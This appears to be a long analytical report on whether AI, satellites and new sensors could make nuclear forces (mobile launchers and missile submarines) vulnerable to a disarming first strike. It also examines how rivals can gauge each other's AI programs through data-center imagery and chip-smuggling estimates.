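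A small radar satellite surveys roughly a hundredth of the ground that each large satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. Matching 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10 billion to $21 billion at ICEYE's prices. This is less than half the old estimate, though small satellites wear out sooner. A constellation of that size is also no longer far-fetched. Li thought that a system of 200 satellites would be too expensive, but SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024.

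The remaining limits are physical. A satellite moves at about 7 kilometers a second, which makes it hard to distinguish a slow truck from the ground around it. Detecting slow trucks takes a large antenna, and adding satellites with small antennas does not fully make up for the lack of one. More satellites do shrink the gaps in coverage and improve the chance that one has a clear view between buildings.

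Software has improved most at identification. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes radar, cameras and AI as merging into a single targeting system that provides almost constant global surveillance. That description fits airfields, as the Chinese company MizarVision's labeled images of American aircraft show. Launchers are harder to identify because there are few of them among many similar vehicles. If a country has 100 launchers and 300,000 heavy trucks, a program that mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher will report 300 false launchers, and the attacker will have to aim at 400 targets to be sure of covering the 100 real ones. At an error rate of one in 100,000, the program will report only three false launchers. AI could therefore remove most of the effort of searching, provided that launchers and trucks look different.

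A missile launcher can be made to look like an ordinary truck. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a program to develop an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a normal semi-truck. The two vehicles weighed about the same, and Fetter and Sankaran conclude that no one could have told them apart even in the sharpest satellite images. Crews can also jam radars, scatter decoys and send large amounts of false radio traffic, which generative AI makes easier to produce. A country can save its best countermeasures for wartime, so an attacker trains and tests its software on launchers that are not yet using them. A disarming strike has to work the first time, so the attacker could not learn from its mistakes as it could in a conventional war.

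### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and its rival has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 percent against each launcher, and for a 90 percent chance it would need about 99.9 percent. With only 20 launchers, a 95 percent success rate would give the attacker about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all.

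These figures again treat each launcher's fate as independent, but launchers share tunnels, roads and commanders as well as codes. Wu notes that China stores mobile missiles in underground facilities, where an attacker could trap them by destroying the entrances. The next table assumes that the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sealing each tunnel network with all its launchers inside.

| Where the 100 launchers are | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
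|---|---|---|
| Each hidden separately | 5 | 0.6% |
| 20 tunnel networks with 5 launchers each | 5 | 36% |
| 5 tunnel networks with 20 launchers each | 5 | 77% |
| One tunnel network | 5 | 95% |

An analyst who reported only the average would describe all four forces as equally safe. Wu mentions other weaknesses of this kind. China could launch its missiles only from sites that its army had surveyed in advance, so an attacker that destroyed all the sites would not need to find the missiles. Each launch unit of the DF-21, an older mobile missile, had six vehicles, which made it easier to spot than a single truck.

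The attacker is also exposed to shared failures. If every detection depends on one radar constellation, jamming it could save all the launchers at once. Suppose the attacker has the 99.3 percent success rate that gives it an even chance of destroying the whole force. If there is also a one-in-five chance that jamming blinds the constellation and saves at least one launcher, the attacker's chance falls to 40 percent, and even perfect weapons could not raise it above 80 percent. The Stanton proposal calls space radar a potential single point of failure for this reason. It contrasts jammers and decoys, which are cheap, with quieting submarines, which was so difficult that Soviet submarines were vulnerable for a long time.

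Neither side can measure these shared failures well. The defender doesn't know whether the attacker has found its tunnels, and the attacker doesn't know whether its radar will work during an attack. A cautious defender assumes its force is weaker than the average suggests, while a cautious attacker assumes the defender's force is stronger. Caution on both sides helps prevent a first strike, but it also encourages the defender to build more weapons.

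### Uncertainty as protection

Chinese scholars have developed this idea furthest. Wu argues that China has long relied on "first strike uncertainty," which means keeping an attacker from being confident that it could destroy every Chinese weapon. The usual Western standard is assured retaliation, which requires that some weapons survive even a surprise attack on a force at its normal level of readiness. Wu quotes the former American national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who wrote that an attacker's success rate must be "very near 100 per cent" and that anything less is good enough only for deterrence.

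China never met the stricter standard in the periods Wu has studied. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case. Wu infers that China's leaders have set a very low standard for what is enough to deter. They also accepted some vulnerability to keep political control of the weapons, for example by storing most warheads away from the missiles in peacetime.

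It is hard to know whether this uncertainty deterred anyone. According to Ludvik, no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in a disarming strike, but conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography all helped prevent one. A great power that never wanted to attack would also have held back.

Because of this strategy, Beijing treats secrecy about numbers and locations as protection. Under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their silos, which did little to help an attacker because each side had so many weapons. Li explains that China protected its roughly 20 fixed long-range missiles partly by never saying how many it had. An attacker could hit every silo it knew about and still fear that it had missed one. If the attacker thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an undiscovered missile,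 it cannot expect more than an 80 percent chance of complete success, however good its weapons are. In a force of 20, the count is almost as sensitive as the locations, because an attacker who knows the count also knows when to stop looking.

Washington's refusal to say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability gives China another reason for caution. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should keep and improve its ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, and reported that this refusal made Chinese experts distrust Washington. Li worried less about an attack out of the blue than about coercion, because a US government that believes it can disarm China may take greater risks over Taiwan.

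Secrecy also leads some outsiders to assume the worst, as American analysts did about Soviet missiles before 1961. Wu had to rebut claims that China had thousands of warheads. China was thought to have about 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for some 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Wu assumed that about half of it was in reserve, which left enough for 200 to 300 warheads. The claims might have gained less attention if Beijing had published a number. Secrecy also becomes less effective as sensors improve. Li expected the United States eventually to become confident that it had found all of China's fixed missiles, and saw mobile missiles as a way to make it uncertain again.

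Chinese opinion on AI is divided. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken deterrence and intensify arms races. But a 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders who distrust each other more reliable information, and that a state could offset the resulting danger to its missiles by strengthening its silos. That advice looks weak if Lieber and Press are right about missile accuracy.

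### What the hider can do

The safest response is to hide missiles better, with decoys, radio silence, tree-lined roads and covered trucks, because this doesn't threaten anyone or shorten anyone's time to decide. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, without their warheads and in cloudy weather. The movements would show that China could evade tracking, and nobody would mistake them for preparations to attack. But the same tricks defeat treaty monitors, who cannot count missiles in trucks that look like any other truck. An attacker who knows about the disguise may also target ordinary trucks.

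Some improvements to the missiles have mixed effects. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* notes that North Korea's solid-fuel missiles are harder to find because they need no fuel trucks and spend less time in the open. They are also quicker to launch, so South Korea and the United States would have less warning of an attack.

Launchers are easiest to destroy in their garrisons, so a state that fears an attack wants to send them out as soon as a crisis begins. Early dispersal is dangerous because a rival cannot easily tell it from preparation for a first strike. Fetter and Sankaran add that satellites could increase this danger even if they cannot track launchers on the road. If they detect that the launchers are about to leave, the rival may attack, seeing a last chance to destroy them together. Waiting is no better for the defender if the garrisons are exposed. Keeping some launchers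 on the road at all times removes much of this pressure, but it is expensive and puts nuclear weapons on public roads more often unless the warheads stay in storage.

A state could also launch on warning, firing its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Tracking would then be almost useless to the attacker, because its warheads would reach empty launchers. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust and reported several incoming American missiles. Launching on warning would also force China to keep its missiles readier than before. Li cites an exercise in which preparing and firing a missile took 27 minutes, almost twice the flight time of a warhead from a submarine 4,000 kilometers away. Li feared most that American officials would claim they could track every launcher,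 whether or not they could, and that China would respond by mounting nuclear warheads on missiles it had previously moved without them.

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American capabilities could push China to expand its forces or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since moved some way in both directions. It has built silo fields in its northwest, and Saalman notes that a November 2025 government white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is developing. In the same paper, China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

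*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (Wu 2022) examined whether a major conventional war between China and the United States might cause China to fire its missiles for fear of losing them, an unauthorized launch, or an American strike to limit damage. It rated the overall risk of such escalation as extremely low, provided both sides plan and fight with restraint. That condition might not hold if American forces were hunting conventional launchers that share bases with nuclear ones.

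Building more launchers makes a successful first strike less likely, as the comparison of 20 launchers with 100 shows, but it also encourages the rival to build more. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, interprets China's buildup as an attempt to secure its ability to retaliate. But the Pentagon's November 2021 estimate that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030 alarmed Washington.

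## Engineering studies of finding submarines and of a complete first strike

China and Russia base missiles on submarines as well as trucks, so either could still retaliate from the sea after losing every mobile launcher. The United States has no missile trucks and keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than either of them, and Britain bases its entire deterrent on submarines. Seawater stops radio waves and most light within a short distance, so the radar and cameras that search for trucks are of little use against a submarine that stays deep.

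### Listening

Sound travels much farther in water than light does, so navies hunt submarines mainly with passive sonar, an array of underwater microphones that picks up the noise of a submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller. The submarine cannot tell that anyone is listening, but a lone listener learns only the direction of the noise and has to maneuver to estimate the distance.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American listening equipment could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between Japanese islands. A long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine, such as a missile submarine on patrol, from 5 to 63 kilometers away and a fast one from 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow submarine from only 1 to 6 kilometers away.

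The estimates vary so widely because conditions at sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can be a hundred times stronger in one season than in another. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a hundredfold rise in noise would cut the listening range to a tenth. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has been rising about tenfold a decade as shipping grows. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that ocean warming is shortening the range of underwater detection in most areas it studied.

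Submarines have also become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Navies can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, but a submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has time to steer clear.

Soviet missile submarines were noisier and easier to find during the Cold War. American attack submarines followed them out of port and stayed behind them. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

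### Magnetism, lasers and wakes

Other sensors look for traces that quieting does not remove.

| What the sensor looks for | Reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field from the different metals in the hull | Tens of meters | Natural noise hides it |
| Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field by the steel hull | About 1 km, with claims of 6 km for quantum sensors | The signal falls with the cube of the distance |
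| Laser light reflected from the hull (lidar) | Perhaps 200 m below the surface | Clouds, and false contacts from other objects of similar size |
| Ripples and temperature changes that a wake leaves at the surface, seen by radar satellites | Wide areas, but only for fast or shallow submarines | Depth, low speed and wind |

The magnetic signal weakens so quickly that a sensor must detect a signal 216 times weaker at 6 kilometers than at 1 kilometer. A decoy with a small magnet can imitate a signal that weak.

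A satellite would need a very powerful laser to search for submarines with lidar. It moves at about 7 kilometers a second, and Stefanick estimates that it would need at least three laser pulses on a hull 10 meters wide. That means about 2,000 pulses a second and a 2-kilowatt laser, which would search only a narrow track. If the track were 10 meters wide, searching a strip 10 kilometers wide would take a thousand times the power, or 2 megawatts, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds also cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time.

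The United States and the Soviet Union both put a great deal of effort into detecting submarine wakes by radar, starting in the 1970s. Stefanick knows of no evidence that a satellite can reliably detect a missile submarine that stays deep and moves slowly. The method might work better for the defender, since attack submarines hunting in shallow coastal water have to stay near the surface and sometimes move fast.

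### What software can recover

Software can detect a fainter sound by averaging over a longer time, but the gain is limited. With the usual kind of averaging, a signal a tenth as strong takes a hundred times as long to detect, so a detection that once took one minute would take 100 minutes. A submarine moving at 9 kilometers an hour would travel 15 kilometers in that time.

Making the software more sensitive produces more false alarms. A search of a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour, nearly all about empty water. Programs that link detections into tracks then begin to follow submarines that do not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, these programs lose their real targets, even with unlimited computing power.

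Neural networks improve some of these steps, though the published ones still do worse as the signal weakens. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and the use of AI to process passive sonar. It concluded that AI processing of passive sonar is the only emerging technology that can improve detection, and that the improvement is gradual. AI may also help the side hiding submarines more than the side searching for them. A navy can collect years of recordings in its own waters, where it knows which ships were present, but has far fewer from a rival's waters. Software can also generate convincing submarine noise for decoys, although playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker is already fairly easy.

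### How long a search takes

Stefanick works through a hypothetical search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, each in a known patrol area of 600,000 square kilometers. Two American attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometers an hour, detecting everything within 10 kilometers with no false alarms. Together they sweep 400 square kilometers an hour, so they cover the area once in about 63 days.

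That would be enough if the missile submarine stood still, but a moving one can enter water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding it within t days is therefore 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 percent after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five submarines is only about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after about 180 days.

This example assumes that nobody interferes with the hunters, so their real odds would be worse. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions," waters near home that they can guard with seabed microphones, mines and aircraft. The longer an attack submarine searches, the more likely it is to pass one of these microphones. If the guards find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, they have a 75 percent chance of finding the intruder before it finds a missile submarine. American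 missile submarines do not need bastions, because their patrol areas are about ten times as large and a search would take about ten times as long.

An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by trailing each one from port, as the United States did in the Cold War. But the United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. By a common rule of thumb, keeping one attack submarine on a trail takes three in the fleet, so trailing ten missile submarines would occupy 30 of the 50. A war over Taiwan would also create urgent demand for attack submarines elsewhere.

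Underwater drones could do some of this trailing, but they run out of energy within days or weeks. Each would then have to hand over to another at a place no one could know in advance. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 kilometers, and even that range would require a loud sound source. Covering 10 million square kilometers at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

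### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Published forecasts disagree by decades. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, concluded that by the 2050s better hiding would reduce the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely." *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, an article by the study's researchers in ANU Reporter, gives at least a 75 percent chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, and 90 percent from some perspectives. The researchers used software designed for questions on which the data are poor and experts disagree, so the percentages summarize judgments rather than the results of a simulated search.

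An article from City St George's, a university in London, predicts that networked drones, radar satellites and better magnetic sensors will leave even the quietest submarines fewer places to hide. Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent as early as the mid-2030s. It also reports a Chinese claim that one such system could cut enemy submarines' survival rate to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on what each target sounds like.

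Sanchez, by contrast, thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely, and Stefanick expects them to stay secure for at least 20 years. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies forecast different things. The Australian researchers asked whether navies will be able to detect submarines, whereas Stefanick asked whether an attacker could keep track of several at once while their owner jams, deceives and hunts the trackers. Even if the ocean became transparent enough to put many submarines at risk, an attacker might still be unable to find one or two.

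### A century of progress in ten years

All of these forecasts depend on how fast research moves. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of research would then yield a century's worth of progress, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as they would otherwise have been in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, each meant to serve for decades. Before the last one first deploys, sensing would have reached a level once expected fifty years after that submarine retires.

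Pruet and colleagues call the example "not purely speculative," though they do not predict it. Researchers already use AI to pick out magnetic signals from noise and to look for new superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance and can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors. Today's superconducting sensors need heavy cooling, so one that worked at higher temperatures would be much easier to deploy in large numbers across an ocean.

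Magnetic detection illustrates how much a century of progress might help an attacker. A sensor with a range of 6 kilometers covers about 113 square kilometers, so an attacker would need roughly 88,000 of them to cover 10 million square kilometers of ocean. If sensors became a thousand times more sensitive and their range grew to 60 kilometers, about 900 would be enough. But more sensitive sensors also pick up more of the sea's natural magnetic noise, and improving them doesn't reduce the noise itself.

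The example also speeds up only the research on finding submarines, but work on decoys, jamming and quieting would presumably go faster too. The hider is still at some disadvantage, because a navy can replace a sensor network every few years but keeps a submarine's hull for about forty.

### Everything at once

Finding the submarines is only part of a disarming strike. Pimpale's essay *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, 2026) lists six things an attacker has to achieve together. It must keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

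Small chances of failure add up across the tasks in a first strike. Suppose an attacker must prevent a launch on warning and destroy each of the three kinds of force, and its chances of success at these four tasks are independent. If each chance is 95 percent, the attacker succeeds at all four 81 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it succeeds 96 percent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-25 chance of nuclear retaliation.

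A first strike is easiest when nobody expects it. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines off the victim's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. Bases are also vulnerable to surprise attacks without nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases in June 2025 with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, reportedly hitting bombers able to carry nuclear weapons.

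In a crisis, launchers disperse and more submarines go to sea, so a complete first strike is most feasible in quiet times, when the attacker has the least reason to take such a risk. The attacker would also have to prepare for months without a leak. Pimpale doubts that the United States could ready most of its bombers without Russian satellites detecting it.

Missile defense is supposed to intercept the warheads that a first strike fails to destroy. The United States has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of stopping a warhead at 55 percent. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. One missile submarine can carry as many as 200. Stopping all 200 with better than 90 percent confidence would take about 2,000 such interceptors in range, even without decoys. Pimpale envisions a system of about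 100,000 interceptors in orbit, of which only a small share would be in range at any moment.

### Would a lead in AI make it possible?

Pimpale thinks that a country with a large lead in AI might meet all six requirements by the mid-2030s. The tasks have so far been too expensive but not physically impossible, and AI could make satellites, interceptors and missiles far cheaper by automating their design. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), two researchers associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider this unlikely. They accept that AI will improve targeting, but doubt that any state could be sure enough of destroying a rival's entire arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of 1,550 deployed warheads, the number New START allowed, would leave about 78.

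They disagree in part about the pace of research. Pimpale assumes that AI in the 2030s can do most programming and office work and much engineering design, and expects a country with a sufficient lead to achieve a disarming capability within two to five years. AI can already complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the assumption about programming looks cautious. But research also needs physical experiments, as Pimpale acknowledges. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. The tenfold acceleration in the OpenAI example would require experiments to take up no more than a tenth of the time. Submarine detectors have to be tested at sea, and the most important submarines to test them on belong to another country.

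Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out very fast AI progress. They think the danger depends on whether AI advances faster than other states can adapt, which could leave those states temporarily vulnerable. They also expect armed forces to absorb new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

Pimpale's case for cheap hardware is less convincing. It relies partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still pay the other 31 to 51 percent, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. In Pimpale's example of a reversal in missile defense, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million.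 Most of that drop would have to come from factories and parts. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But much of that price comes from spreading design and testing costs over a few units, and a country that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over far more units with or without AI.

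Cheaper hardware matters more for finding submarines. At $1 million each, Stefanick's 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could afford over several years. He calls the scheme impractical partly because of its scale, and a collapse in costs would weaken that objection, but it would not make the drones' signals harder to hear. Pimpale thinks that satellites can reveal submarines only temporarily and that only drones can keep track of them.

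The two sides also disagree about countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many are cheap and simple, such as netting over roads, decoy vehicles, faster trucks and recordings of submarines. Pimpale agrees that a defender can build tunnels and decoys quickly, but expects an attacker with better AI to overcome countermeasures faster than the defender can invent them. That may be true of software, but an attacker has to discover that a new tunnel exists, and a faster research program does not guarantee that.

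Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A cyberattack on a rival's launch network is especially hard to test, because the test itself could start a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any president would trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to order retaliation if its commanders were dead.

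Pimpale argues that an attacker could build its forces in public and never use them, because a rival convinced that it could not retaliate might give in. The attacker would then not need to be certain that a strike would succeed, but the rival would have to believe that its own weapons were useless. A government that was only half convinced might disperse its forces, or fire them, before the attacker's system was ready. On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument, mainly because the attacker's plan fails if any part of it fails. Their case is weakest if AI speeds up research much faster than governments can dig, build and move.

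### The standstill conundrum

Gottemoeller is more worried about the vulnerability of mobile missiles and submarines than Winter-Levy and Lalwani are, but she does not expect any country to gain a permanent lead. In 2021 she predicted that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would all lose their secure retaliatory forces at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. She calls this the "standstill conundrum," because a state might be unable to respond after a nuclear attack. She had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, but quantum sensing made her less sure.

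Since the major powers are all pursuing the same sensors and AI tools, she expects them to reach "transparency parity," in which every state can find every other state's weapons. The transition would be risky because some states would gain this ability before others. She suggests that equal vulnerability might then be stabilizing, since any new missile would immediately become a target too.

That hope seems doubtful, because a world in which every state's retaliatory weapons are exposed is close to the one Jervis called doubly dangerous. Gottemoeller acknowledges that states would come under the same pressure to fire their submarines' missiles before losing them that they now face with missiles in silos.

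She looks at military remedies first, including better concealment, decoys, electronic countermeasures and active defenses. If there are enough of these, she writes, some forces will probably survive to retaliate, and then adds: "Maybe." She also wants the nuclear powers to negotiate, and proposes three kinds of agreement:

- **Sanctuary.** States would declare that they will not target each other's retaliatory forces.
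- **Predictability.** They would exchange information, set up secure lines for leaders to talk in real time, and extend the old promise not to interfere with satellites to the new sensors.
- **Limits.** They would restrict some technologies or weapons, partly to back up the sanctuary declaration.

A promise not to target submarines is hard to check, because target lists are secret and a navy can change them overnight. A rule that kept attack submarines out of a declared bastion would be easier to verify, since the bastion's owner could listen for intruders with its own underwater microphones. But it would face the difficulty Jervis saw, since American attack submarines enter those waters to hunt attack submarines as well as missile submarines.

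Restrictions on tracking submarines would hinder arms control very little. Satellites can already count missile submarines in port and under construction, so treaty monitors have little need to follow them at sea.

### Fear without vulnerability

Mistakenly believing that a nuclear force is vulnerable can itself be dangerous. Suppose a government wrongly concludes that a rival will soon be able to find its submarines, and so adopts a policy of launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack. If this policy creates a one-in-500 chance each year that a false alarm leads to a launch, the chance of such a launch over 20 years is about 4 percent, even if the rival never finds a submarine.

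Pimpale expects governments that believe AI may weaken their deterrents to expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and target their rivals' satellites and chip industries well before anyone has finished building the new systems. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the two Carnegie researchers, also fear arms races and riskier postures, and advise officials not to describe AI as a wonder weapon.

Pruet and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how abruptly countries expect AI to improve. If the gains come gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would be fighting a war to avoid a modest loss. If it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, an early attack can seem less bad than waiting. A country that believes it will have time to respond feels less pressure to attack, even if that belief is wrong.

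A force can also be more vulnerable than its owner knows, as may have been true of the Soviet submarines that the Americans trailed. The owner may stay calm for years, until a spy or defector reveals how exposed the force has been.

Reassurance is also difficult. Gottemoeller observes that the United States has planned for about 70 years against a disarming strike without knowing how real the danger was. A state that cannot find its rival's submarines has no good way to prove it, because the rival cannot tell whether the state has failed to find them or is hiding its success.

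## What rivals can observe of each other's AI programs today

Pimpale argues that a lead in AI might one day help a state disarm its rival. If so, each government has reason to find out how advanced the other's AI program is. An AI program needs compute, the computing power of specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in large data centers. It also needs algorithms, the methods that turn compute into a capable model, and people who know how to use them. Outsiders can see the data centers well and roughly estimate the number of chips. They can test any model a developer releases, but they learn very little about what developers keep private.

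### Data centers and their power supply

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses images of this equipment to estimate how much compute a site holds. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images of freshly cleared land. They distinguish a data center from a warehouse by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. In images sharp enough to show 30-centimeter details, they count and measure the fans on the cooling units, then use manufacturers' specifications to calculate how much heat the units can remove.

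Analysts estimate how much power a data center's computers use from the heat its cooling equipment can remove, then estimate the number of chips from the power. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Epoch AI's model put the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the flow of cooling water stated in a permit implies about 212. To go from power to chips, suppose, for example, that each chip draws 1,000 watts and the surrounding equipment adds 74 percent. A site that supplies its computers with 100 megawatts could then run about 57,000 chips.

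When Epoch AI compared its model's power estimates with other evidence, the estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. It adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building that size.

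American sites are easier to check because local governments often publish permits. A company that installs diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators. Epoch AI's six sources for the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

In November 2025 the database held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the share was about 46 percent, though the institute's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 megawatts often go undetected. The standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips but has no visible fans.

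Images also cannot show which chips a building contains, who is renting them, or whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Still, images can help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between the announcements and the visible activity at a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a newspaper could afford to check such announcements.

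China publishes less. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated public figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned construction. Outsiders can still follow a particular Chinese site closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, estimates the computing power of a data center in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images can show whether fans are turning, because satellites photograph each color at a slightly different moment and a moving fan leaves colored smears.

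| Date | What the images showed | Estimated compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with its fans turning | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, and a crane still over Building 4 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, and cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the estimate for Horinger were too low by a factor of 1.4, the share would still be about 10 percent, so an American official who feared that Huawei was building a rival to Colossus there could still rule that out. The same error would matter much more under an agreement that limited each site to 200 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the power of Horinger's computers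 at 170 megawatts, and a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 120 to 240, which includes values above and below the limit.

### Chips and smugglers

Customs records show where most chips go. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. But the United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since October 2022, so some buyers have a reason to lie to customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

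Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) tries to estimate the size of the whole illegal chip trade. Public allegations, mainly from indictments and newspaper investigations, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total is hard to estimate because it depends on how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. It would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the trade, and 3 million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch AI discounts some of the allegations, which courts have mostly not yet tested, and combines the result with a second estimate based on the number of dealers inside China and how much each sells. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

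The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a broadly similar estimate for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk made one for both years. These estimates are weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling would bring the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

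Inspecting a warehouse does not always reveal whether chips have been smuggled. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports an allegation that the defendants used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips. A count of chips in China therefore understates what Chinese developers can use.

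### Models, methods and people

A released model is the easiest part of a rival's program to examine. Anyone can pay to use it, or download it if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish theirs, so American researchers can test Chinese models on their own computers for as long as they like. Such tests show only what the rival had achieved by the release date.

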